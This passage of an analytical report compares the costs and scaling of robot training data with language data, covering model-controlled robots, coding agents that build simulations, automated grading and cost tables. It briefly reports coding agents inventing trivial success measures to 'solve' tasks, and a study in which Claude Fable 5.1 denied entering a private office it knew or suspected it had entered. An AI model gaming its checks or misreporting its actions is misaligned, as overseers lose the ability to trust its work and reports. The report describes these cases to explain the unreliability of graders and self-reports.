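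Timing was another weakness. Astra received new images only after each movement, so it could not correct its aim halfway, and in one attempt it missed an object on a conveyor belt. In building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, where some of its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

Other tests show the same ability and limits. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra beat existing methods by wide margins, and that the usual step limits understate what it can do. It also reports that success varies greatly from task to task, and that there is a gap between the model's reasoning and its low-level control. Demonstrations do little to close that gap. Showing Astra one example of a task lowered its average success in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In a pilot study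 in *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a system built on π0.5.

An obvious remedy is to let each model do what it is good at. The robotics company Galbot, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), had Astra correct the robot's targets and prepare its position before π0.5 took over. Together they succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. That figure can't be compared directly with Astra's 22.5 percent, which covers all 42 tasks. Astra did much better at navigation, following spoken-style directions successfully 92 percent of the time. Moving through a building depends heavily on recognising places and objects, and requires little physical contact with them.

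### Coding agents that build simulations and programs

Language models are especially good at writing code, and a simulation is largely code. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an IEEE Spectrum article about research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators. Their coding agents set up simulated tasks and wrote reward functions, the programs that score each attempt, without human demonstrations. An agent can quickly produce dozens of variations on a task, such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei objects that a robot trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions, and that developers still have to test it on real hardware.

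*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that writes the robot's control program. One agent divides a job such as making popcorn into stages. Other agents build a program for each stage from a library of 51 skills, such as finding an object or planning a grasp. The system runs the program in simulation, works out why attempts failed, and edits the program. It rejects any edit that makes the robot slower or less reliable on 100 new simulated examples.

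The first popcorn program succeeded 33 percent of the time. The simulation showed that the gripper was not touching the pan, and after several edits the agents settled on grasping the pan by its handle. Success rose to 94 percent in simulation, and the robot then succeeded in 18 of 20 real attempts. Text often describes people holding pans by their handles, but the agents needed simulated contact to learn that their first grasp had missed. Writing an initial program cost about one cent in language model fees, while improving it took up to 150 minutes, mostly simulation time.

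*GaP* also compares the method with robot models on a simulated grocery task, in which the robot has to put a particular item in a basket:

| Method | Usual positions | Positions of items and basket varied |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 20% |
| π0.5, after GaP moves the camera over the item | 85% | 39% |
| MolmoAct2, after GaP moves the camera over the item | 70% | 66% |
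| GaP alone | 95% | 97% |

The two robot models had apparently learned where things usually were. But GaP had a big advantage, because Chen and colleagues gave it three-dimensional models of the objects and the range of places where they might be. Having that information is realistic in a factory but not in a home. GaP also took 67 seconds on average to move one real item, compared with an industrial standard of about seven.

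The agents depend on building blocks that come from people or from other training data. Some skills in the library are models that can already find objects or plan grasps. In early 2026, The Decoder reported that none of twelve leading models could match human-written robot programs in a single attempt. *CaP-X*, the study behind that report, found that more attempts and better feedback narrowed the gap, even when the agents had only basic commands.

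Coding agents can now build some of the simulations that used to be difficult to make. WATTBA's *Onderzoekers testen robotcode met AI-agents in simulaties* (2026) describes an experiment at Berkeley in which researchers gave Astra a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. Within an hour, Astra had built a simulation that reproduced the way the sponge deformed. A program the agents developed in this simulation worked on a real robot. In another attempt, the robot knocked the rod over because it misjudged the rod's weight, which a video doesn't directly show. The agents could then use footage of the failure to correct the simulation.

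Simulations of whole rooms are slower to make. SceneSmith, a system described in MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*, can take several hours to produce one scene, and its developers had not yet added soft objects such as sponges.

WATTBA also reports that Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, applied the method to its parcel-sorting data. The company says each updated robot now sorts over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 41 a day. Still, existing robots achieved this gain using data the company had already recorded.

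Agents can also run experiments on real robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people help set up safety limits, automatic resets and a way to check success. The agents then try different training methods and keep improving the controller. The project's website reports a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. Language models reduce the skilled work around each experiment, but the robots must still carry out each attempt.

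### Labelling and grading recordings

Each of Liu and colleagues' training examples combines an instruction, camera images and the movement that followed. The gripper records the images and the movement but not the instruction, which a vision-language model can write by describing what happens in the recording. Developers can also use these descriptions to find rare tasks or remove clips in which nothing happens. The descriptions can include the object and the goal, but not how hard the person squeezed unless a sensor measured it.

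Automating the grading of attempts could save even more labour. In the experiment with 96 phone-packing robots, people marked all 9,834 attempts as successes or failures. At ten seconds each, that would take about 27 hours. In *ENPIRE*, the agent writes its own program to recognise success. According to The Decoder, the agent needs only a few minutes of video of good and bad attempts to do this.

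Such graders can make errors that affect training. Chen and colleagues warn that coding agents sometimes invent trivial measures of success to "solve" a task, a form of reward hacking, so they use separate agents to write and test each program. They also found vision-language models unreliable at judging geometry, so their system takes object positions and contacts directly from the simulator.

Some successes are hard to see. A model that used only camera images could easily classify a loose USB-C plug as connected. When the GaP system plugs in a USB-C cable, it tries a spot and continues only if the plug moves more than 3 millimetres under less than 10 newtons of force. It counts the plug as inserted once it is more than 6 millimetres deep at 30 newtons. The robot succeeded in 121 of 130 trials.

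A model's account of its own actions is no more reliable as a label. In 62 of 100 simulated runs by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

### Can anything replace robot experience?

In *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but not replace it. What a model learns from these substitutes transfers best where it can't distinguish them from real robot data, and there are fewer such cases as models become more capable. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by removing details from the images, but then the model loses information it could have used.

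RDT2 shows both the appeal of substitutes for robot data and the restriction Levine describes. Its recordings involved no robot, yet it could control several robot arms. Each arm had to carry the same camera and gripper as the hand-held device used for the recordings, which limits the robot to what that gripper can do. One reader of Levine's essay replied that tennis players build most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task after half a million hours of other recordings. That small amount supports the reader's point, but it doesn't contradict Levine, because the robot data was still necessary.

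Levine's argument applies less directly to text, because nobody presents text to a model as robot data. Text can supply goals and names without resembling a robot's movements. The argument does apply to simulations that a coding agent writes, since their usefulness is limited by how accurate their physics is.

In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jun Jin (2026) accepts that pretraining clearly helps, but doubts that any fixed dataset can prepare a robot for the open world. A language model always receives tokens, even when the topic is unfamiliar, whereas a different drawer handle or a slightly stiffer joint can change the problem for a robot, and new combinations keep appearing. Jin also argues that attaching an action expert to a vision-language model creates a bottleneck, because the model's summary of a scene leaves out much of what the robot needs, such as its joint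 forces and recent movements.

Jin proposes that the missing ingredient is experience, defined as a full cycle in which the robot observes, acts, sees the consequences and incurs some loss. Hours alone would be a poor measure of experience, because a robot may learn far more from one failure that a person corrects than from ten thousand easy successes. Jin would therefore weight each interaction by how much it adds to the robot's reusable skills. This resembles the finding that language models learn most from tasks they sometimes fail. Jin gives no way to calculate the weights in advance.

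Jin's argument does not prove that robots "cannot" be pretrained. It shows that nobody has established how much data would be enough, so an achievable amount might be enough. Jin also gave the talk behind the article in May 2026, before Astra beat specialised robot models at generalisation without any training on the tasks. But Astra still failed about 70 percent of those attempts, so it is not ready for the open world.

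### A shared asset that robots depend on

The best evidence that robots benefit from progress in language models comes from comparing two OpenAI models. With the same cameras, commands and motion-planning software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent of RoboDojo attempts and Astra in 22.5 percent. A robotics company that used such a system could have gotten the same improvement by switching models. The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from text, since Astra also handles images and its training data may have included much besides text.

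How much robotics depends on text-trained models varies with the method. A robot that Astra controls directly needs the model for every movement. A program written by GaP needs no coding agent once it is finished, though some steps may still use a vision-language model to interpret camera images. The developer of a vision-language-action model can download a starting model once and keep it, so later restrictions on newer models would not take it away.

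Better general-purpose models don't necessarily narrow language's lead, because they also get better at writing software and proving theorems. The lead should narrow most in jobs where the hard part for a robot is understanding what to do. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, where GalaxeaVLA succeeded 20.4 percent of the time and Astra 4 percent, developers still have more to gain from recordings of physical work.

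## The cost of the next unit of data, compared across domains

Language developers pay for rewritten text by the token and for reinforcement learning by the task, while robotics developers pay for video by the hour and for robot practice by the attempt. These units can't be converted into one another, so a fair comparison also has to consider how much of the purchased data is usable, how much it costs to check, and what determines its price.

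### What each kind of data costs

Rewritten text is the cheapest kind of data to add. Niklaus and colleagues' FinePhrase dataset cost about nine cents per million tokens to make, assuming $3 per chip-hour. A reinforcement learning task costs $200 to $2,000, and on Mechanize's assumptions, each training run adds $480 of computing for 64 attempts at the task.

The most detailed prices for robot data come from *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a system that uses a coding agent in place of a person steering the robot. The agent receives a description of the task and one short recording of the robot in the room where it will work. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a program that does the task there. A video model then redraws the simulated footage to look like the real room, while the simulator supplies the exact movements. Another agent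 compares each finished episode (one recorded attempt) with the simulation before accepting it.

On five two-armed tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel, controllers trained on 100 of these episodes per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real attempts. Controllers trained on the same number of teleoperated episodes succeeded in 84. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured lights, the first group succeeded in 87 and the second in 46. Without the redrawing, the same simulated movements shown with ordinary computer graphics led to only 26 successes in the original room.

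For N accepted episodes of one task, the average cost per episode is:

c(N) = $26/N + $0.80

The $26 covers the agent's setup of the task, and the $0.80 per episode covers simulation, redrawing, review and rejected attempts. An episode costs $1.06 on average in a batch of 100 and $0.83 in a batch of 1,000. The first hour of data for a new task costs $107, and each further hour costs $81. These costs assume the developer runs the video model on rented chips. At the published price of one commercial service, redrawing one episode would cost $12 to $63.

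Whether this beats teleoperation depends on wages. Zhang and colleagues were quoted about $117 per hour for a full service in China. They had no quote for North America, so they used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate labour costs from a web survey and their own records, which gave about $290 per usable hour. The estimate assumes that operators earn $40 an hour, that a quarter of episodes are unusable, and that supervision and review add 45 percent to operators' pay. Under other assumptions they considered, the estimate ranges from $190 to $520.

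Other researchers assume much lower pay, such as $17.44 an hour in *EgoMirror* (2026) and $7.25 in *SUN* (2026). In *SUN*, training a simulated controller cost an average of $6.95 per task. Even with human pay at $7.25 an hour, simulated demonstrations became cheaper than human ones once that training cost was spread over enough of them.

Human video needs less labour than teleoperation. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, whereas one person could film about 45 minutes of human video in an hour. At $17.44 an hour, labour costs about $75 for an hour of teleoperated data and $23 for an hour of human video. Figure's Index app seems to pay only about $3, presumably because contributors can film chores they would do anyway.

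The share of video that is usable varies widely. The AI company Reka turned 10,865 raw hours of household video into 10,200 processed hours, or 94 percent. According to a rumour in Peng's November article on low-quality robot data, one buyer could use only 10 to 20 percent. Reka and the buyer may simply have applied different standards.

| Kind of data | Price | Usable share | Checking | Time to feedback | Price mainly follows |
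|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | $0.09 per million tokens | No clear figure | Very little per document | None until a model trains on it | Computing |
| Reinforcement learning task in software | $200–2,000, plus about $480 of computing per training run | Useful at pass rates of about 2–70% | Grader is expensive to build but cheap to run | Half an hour to three hours | Skilled labour |
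| Egocentric video | About $3 per filmed hour | 10–94% | Automatic filters and audits for cheating | None until a model trains on it | Labour |
| Teleoperation | $117–290 per usable hour | About 75% of episodes | Supervision and review add about 45% to operators' pay | About a minute | Labour and robots |
| Simulated attempt | $0.80, or $81 per hour | Price includes rejects | Included in the price | Minutes | Computing |

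Rewritten text and human video have no built-in score, so developers have to train a model on them to find out how useful they are. A teleoperator can see within about a minute whether the robot succeeded, but not whether the recording will make good training data.

These prices partly support the claim that language and physical domains are on an equal footing. Computing is most of the price of rewritten text and simulated attempts, while labour is most of the price of software tasks, human video and teleoperation. A language developer who needs new office tasks has to pay experts, much as a robotics company has to pay operators.

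### What $1 billion buys

| Kind of data | Amount for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text | 11 quadrillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | 500,000 to 5 million |
| Egocentric video | 333 million filmed hours, of which 33 million to 313 million are usable |
| Teleoperation | 3.4 million to 8.5 million usable hours |
| Simulated attempts | 0.9 billion to 1.25 billion, or about 9 million to 12 million hours |

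The range for software tasks excludes the cost of attempting them. If the same budget also has to pay for one training run, at $480 per task, it covers only 400,000 to 1.5 million tasks.

Money is often not the tightest limit. Eleven quadrillion tokens would restate the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens of web text more than a hundred times, and each further paraphrase of a page teaches a model less. Training on rewrites also takes much more compute than generating them. By the formula that Roberts and colleagues use, a 22-billion-parameter model needs about 19 times as many operations to learn from a rewritten token as SmolLM2 needs to produce it.

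Human video needs people to film it. At its reported upload rate, Index would take 21 years to gather 333 million hours. Simulated data needs a real recording for every new task and place, so a million tasks would require a million recordings.

The range for teleoperation roughly agrees with *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, which estimates that running 1,000 robots on varied work for a year would cost about $1 billion. If the robots never stopped, they would log 8.8 million hours, but breaks and failed attempts would leave far fewer usable hours.

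Even on the least favourable of these figures, human video yields nearly four times as many usable hours per dollar as teleoperation, and each hour may also improve a robot's performance more. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded 65 percent of the time. Replacing a quarter of those minutes with human video raised success to 72.5 percent, and human video alone raised it to 95 percent. The researchers attribute the gains to smoother movements, less idle time and wider coverage of the workspace. But they designed their method to learn from human video, so the result may not hold for other methods.

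### Which prices fall by themselves

Data whose main cost is computing should get cheaper even if developers don't change how they produce it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimate that it has fallen 13-fold a year. The decline is 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

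Rewriting should benefit the most, because the job doesn't get harder and a small model does it well enough. A 13-fold fall in price would reduce it from nine cents per million tokens to less than one. Reinforcement learning benefits less. The model being trained has to make the attempts, and for a leading developer that is usually its newest and most expensive model. The expert who builds the task also still has to be paid. If a task costs $1,000 to build and the attempts cost $480, making the attempts 13 times cheaper would reduce the total only from $1,480 to about $1,037.

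Some robot data would gain more than that. *EgoMirror* describes a way to turn human video into robot demonstrations for about $0.68 per 20 seconds, of which $0.10 is for filming. If the computing became 13 times cheaper, the total would be about $0.14. Commercial suppliers charge $1 to $3 for robot episodes of similar length. However, Roodman and Bye measured language models, and video generation may get cheaper at a different rate.

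Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 list prices with models' benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. That price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, and the data could not establish a fall in the price per completed task. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a fall of 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. Estimates also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

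Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market. A developer who needs a rewriter can choose the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman and Bye's measure suits that purpose better, but it suits long software tasks less well. One reader of their article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly.

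If the cost of simulated robot data fell at even the slower rate, 40 percent in a year, the first hour for a new task would cost about $64 instead of $107. That is roughly half the current Chinese quote for teleoperation. The cost already depends on the choice of agent. Zhang and colleagues tried six combinations of models and software on three tasks and found that setting up a task cost $12 to $124, largely in line with the models' token prices. The cheapest combination needed extra instructions and produced some movements too fast for the real robot.

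Developers can also replace labour with computing. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), teleoperation took 48 seconds of a person's time per demonstration. The alternative took about a minute of filming and scanning, then 25 minutes of computer preparation. One graphics card then generated 2,000 demonstrations in two hours. Language developers do something similar when they have a model generate its own programming puzzles.

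### How long the gap in hours would take to close

Reading a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take a person about 750 million hours. At 43,200 hours a day, Index would need about 47 years to collect that much video. With the hundredfold growth that Figure is aiming for, it would need about six months. (Using Goldberg's round figure of 100,000 years instead makes both times about a sixth longer.) Filtering could lengthen them considerably:

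| Usable share | At the reported rate | At 100 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 47 years | 6 months |
| 48%, as in *Open-HumanWAM* | 99 years | 1 year |
| 10%, the low end of the rumour | 475 years | 4.8 years |

Hundredfold growth would also be expensive, since Index would pay out about $13 million a day at $3 an hour. Figure has pledged at least $1 billion for data and computing over 12 months, and $1 billion would cover only 77 days of these payments. The app would also need about 4.4 million weekly contributors if each filmed as much as contributors do now. Figure would therefore have to pay less per hour, spend more or grow more slowly.

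The whole 750 million hours would cost about $2.25 billion, or $11 billion to $22 billion if only 10 to 20 percent of the footage were usable. That is a lot for one company but less so for the industry. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that venture funding for humanoid robots was more than double the full-year record set in 2025.

Nobody knows whether a capable robot needs 750 million hours. Yao Maoqing, the chairman of Maniformer, told Peng that physical AI would eventually need tens or even hundreds of millions of hours. Index could collect 100 million in a little over six years at its reported rate, or in 23 days at a hundred times that rate. Existing video could also help. Goldberg estimated that YouTube held 35,000 years of it, or about 300 million hours, but thought that software could not recover hand movements precisely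 enough for robots to learn reliably from the footage. The human-video experiments of 2026 suggest that imprecise estimates of those movements are already useful.

### Does old text add to new data or multiply it?

Whether language keeps its lead depends on how old data combines with new. Purely as an illustration, suppose language starts with 300 units of usable data and robotics with one, and that reducible error, the part that more data can remove, is proportional to D^−0.3, where D is the amount of data. Language then has 300^−0.3, or 18 percent, of the reducible error that robotics has.

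If old and new data simply add up, and each domain gains x new units, language's error as a share of robotics' error becomes:

((300 + x)/(1 + x))^−0.3

If the old text instead makes every new unit ten times as productive for language, the share becomes:

((300 + 10x)/(1 + x))^−0.3

| New units in each domain | If old and new data add up | If old text makes new data ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
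| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 37% | 34% |
| 100 | 66% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

If old and new data simply add together, language's lead vanishes as both domains grow, because 300 old units hardly matter beside 10,000 new ones. If old text instead multiplies the value of new data, language's error stays near half that of robotics however much both domains add. Robotics could then catch up only by adding about ten times as much data as language, which it could do on the same budget if its data cost a tenth as much per unit.

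Even a permanent relative lead may come to matter less. After 10,000 new units of data, the reducible error is 6 percent of robotics' starting error in robotics and 3 percent of it in language, so the gap has shrunk from 82 percentage points to three.

Some evidence supports simply adding old and new data together. The Chinchilla formula gives every token the same weight. When Qin, Dong and colleagues trained models on synthetic mathematics, they represented earlier learning as an amount of data the model already had, and that amount matters less as new examples accumulate. Human proofs would likewise make almost no difference to AlphaProof's total, because it generated far more proofs than it was given.

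Counting examples in this way misses what made AlphaProof's later attempts productive. In reinforcement learning, a model that starts with a 2 percent pass rate needs 200 times fewer attempts per success than one that starts at 0.01 percent, which is strong evidence that earlier data multiplies the value of new data. The rewriting experiments support the same conclusion. Roberts and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, so the results should have been equal if only the number of tokens mattered. But replacing all the web pages with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, and on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80. SmolLM2 had learned from large collections of code and mathematics, and that older text made each new token more useful.

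Old data can multiply the value of new data in robotics too. *SiMDex* (2026) describes adding a fixed set of human video to between 3 and 25 hours of robot data. The video raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points with about 3 hours of robot data and 17.3 points with about 6, and it still helped with 25. Its benefit should have shrunk steadily as robot data increased if it were only a substitute for that data. The 25-hour dataset included some poor early recordings, which may have made the video look more valuable. Text-trained models also make robot data more productive. If they doubled its value while old text made new language data ten times as productive, language's error would settle at 62 percent of robotics' error, compared with 50 percent without the doubling.

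Old text probably doesn't multiply the value of new data by a constant factor. It helps most when a model without it would almost never succeed. Once a robot fleet succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, it produces plenty of successes to learn from, so a better starting point adds little. The effect of old text is therefore better modelled as multiplying the value of new data in the early stages of a difficult task, and as adding to it when a system has already practised a narrow skill heavily. Language's lead would last longest if developers kept moving on to tasks where models succeed occasionally with old text and never without it.

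Errors in the two domains are not strictly comparable either. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next token, while a robot model's error usually measures how far its predicted movement is from a recorded one, so halving them doesn't mean the same thing. The exponents also differ. With the exponent of 0.225 that Liu and colleagues found for robot data, a tenfold advantage in productivity would leave language's error at 60 percent, not 50. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that a person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's mistake, whereas a robot's mistake could injure or kill somebody. A robot may therefore need a much lower error before anyone can use it.

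### How the industry judged the gap in late 2026

In late 2026, people in robotics mostly agreed that data was still scarce but disagreed about how quickly that was changing. In September, Yao told Peng that the bottleneck had eased and that data collection had become self-reinforcing. Maniformer had just produced its 20,000th set of recording equipment. Peng nevertheless described a consensus that robots did not yet have enough data for a leap in ability like the one that produced ChatGPT, and reported that there was still several orders of magnitude less physical data than language data.

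Li Yi, the chairman of 51World, another Chinese company that sells data-collection tools, thought expectations were too high. He compared the excitement to that around self-driving cars in about 2016, after which nearly a hundred companies dropped out. He still expected robots to match people's range of abilities within his lifetime.

Jinga was more pessimistic about the present. At the end of November, she told Lichtenberg that physical AI was "lagging massively behind the digital AI" because the industry lacked training data. She said humanoid robot makers were scrambling to build practice gyms and record people wearing goggles and gloves. Dexory sells data that its robots collect in warehouses, so it benefits if people believe such data is rare, just as Maniformer benefits if people believe that buying more data works.

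They also disagreed about which data was missing. Figure emphasises variety, while Andrei Danescu, Dexory's chief executive, argued that useful data is repetitive and boring, because only continuous recording shows how an operation changes from day to day. Both can be right for their own products, since a system that tracks pallets needs data from the same shelves every day and a household robot needs data from many different kitchens.

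Goldberg thinks the safest bet for the next few years is to put robots into paid work and record what they do, which is similar to Dexory's approach. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years while collecting data. Customers pay for the sorting, so each additional hour of recordings costs very little, as web text once did.
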